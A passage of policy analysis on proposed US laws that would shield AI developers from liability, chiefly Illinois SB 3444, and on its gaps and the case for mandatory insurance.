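Some legislators would instead protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect those that disclose how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). PYMNTS reports that the protection would apply only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the product. Ohio's House Bill 628 would give a developer a presumption against liability if a licensed verifier checks its system. According to CSIS, victims could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of something like intentional misconduct or concealed risks.

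Illinois bill SB 3444 comes closest of these to an adherence condition. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that commits what would be a crime with no meaningful human involvement.

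This would give developers a strong reason to follow their own protocols. A developer that skipped a promised biology test could lose its protection against billions of dollars in claims, and victims' lawyers would look for the lapse without an insurer having to pay them to do it. But the developer would write the protocol, and the bill sets no minimum for any of the topics the protocol must summarize, which include tests, danger thresholds and "potential actions the developer may take". A developer could delete the biology test in March, publish the shorter protocol, follow it, and release the model in April with its protection intact.

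Another gap is that the bill requires developers to follow their protocols only before release, so a developer could apparently switch off its monitoring afterwards and stay protected. It could also skip both the protocol and the report for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency.

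Weil and Arnold warned in 2025 that such protections would greatly weaken a developer's incentive to take precautions the law did not expressly require. SB 3444 would also remove most of the reason to buy catastrophe insurance, because the developer would remain liable only for reckless or intentional harm, and California law already forbids insurers to cover intentional harm. If a careless developer's model helped a terrorist kill 500 people, the victims' families could get nothing from the developer, and no insurer would owe them anything.

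The Price-Anderson Act also limited nuclear operators' liability, but in return it required them to provide a fund for victims. SB 3444, as introduced, has no such requirement. A legislature that wanted to protect developers from liability could require them to carry insurance that pays victims without proof of fault, and end the protection if the insurance lapsed. The insurer would then have a reason to read the developer's safety protocol before agreeing to provide coverage, and to object if the developer removed the biology test.
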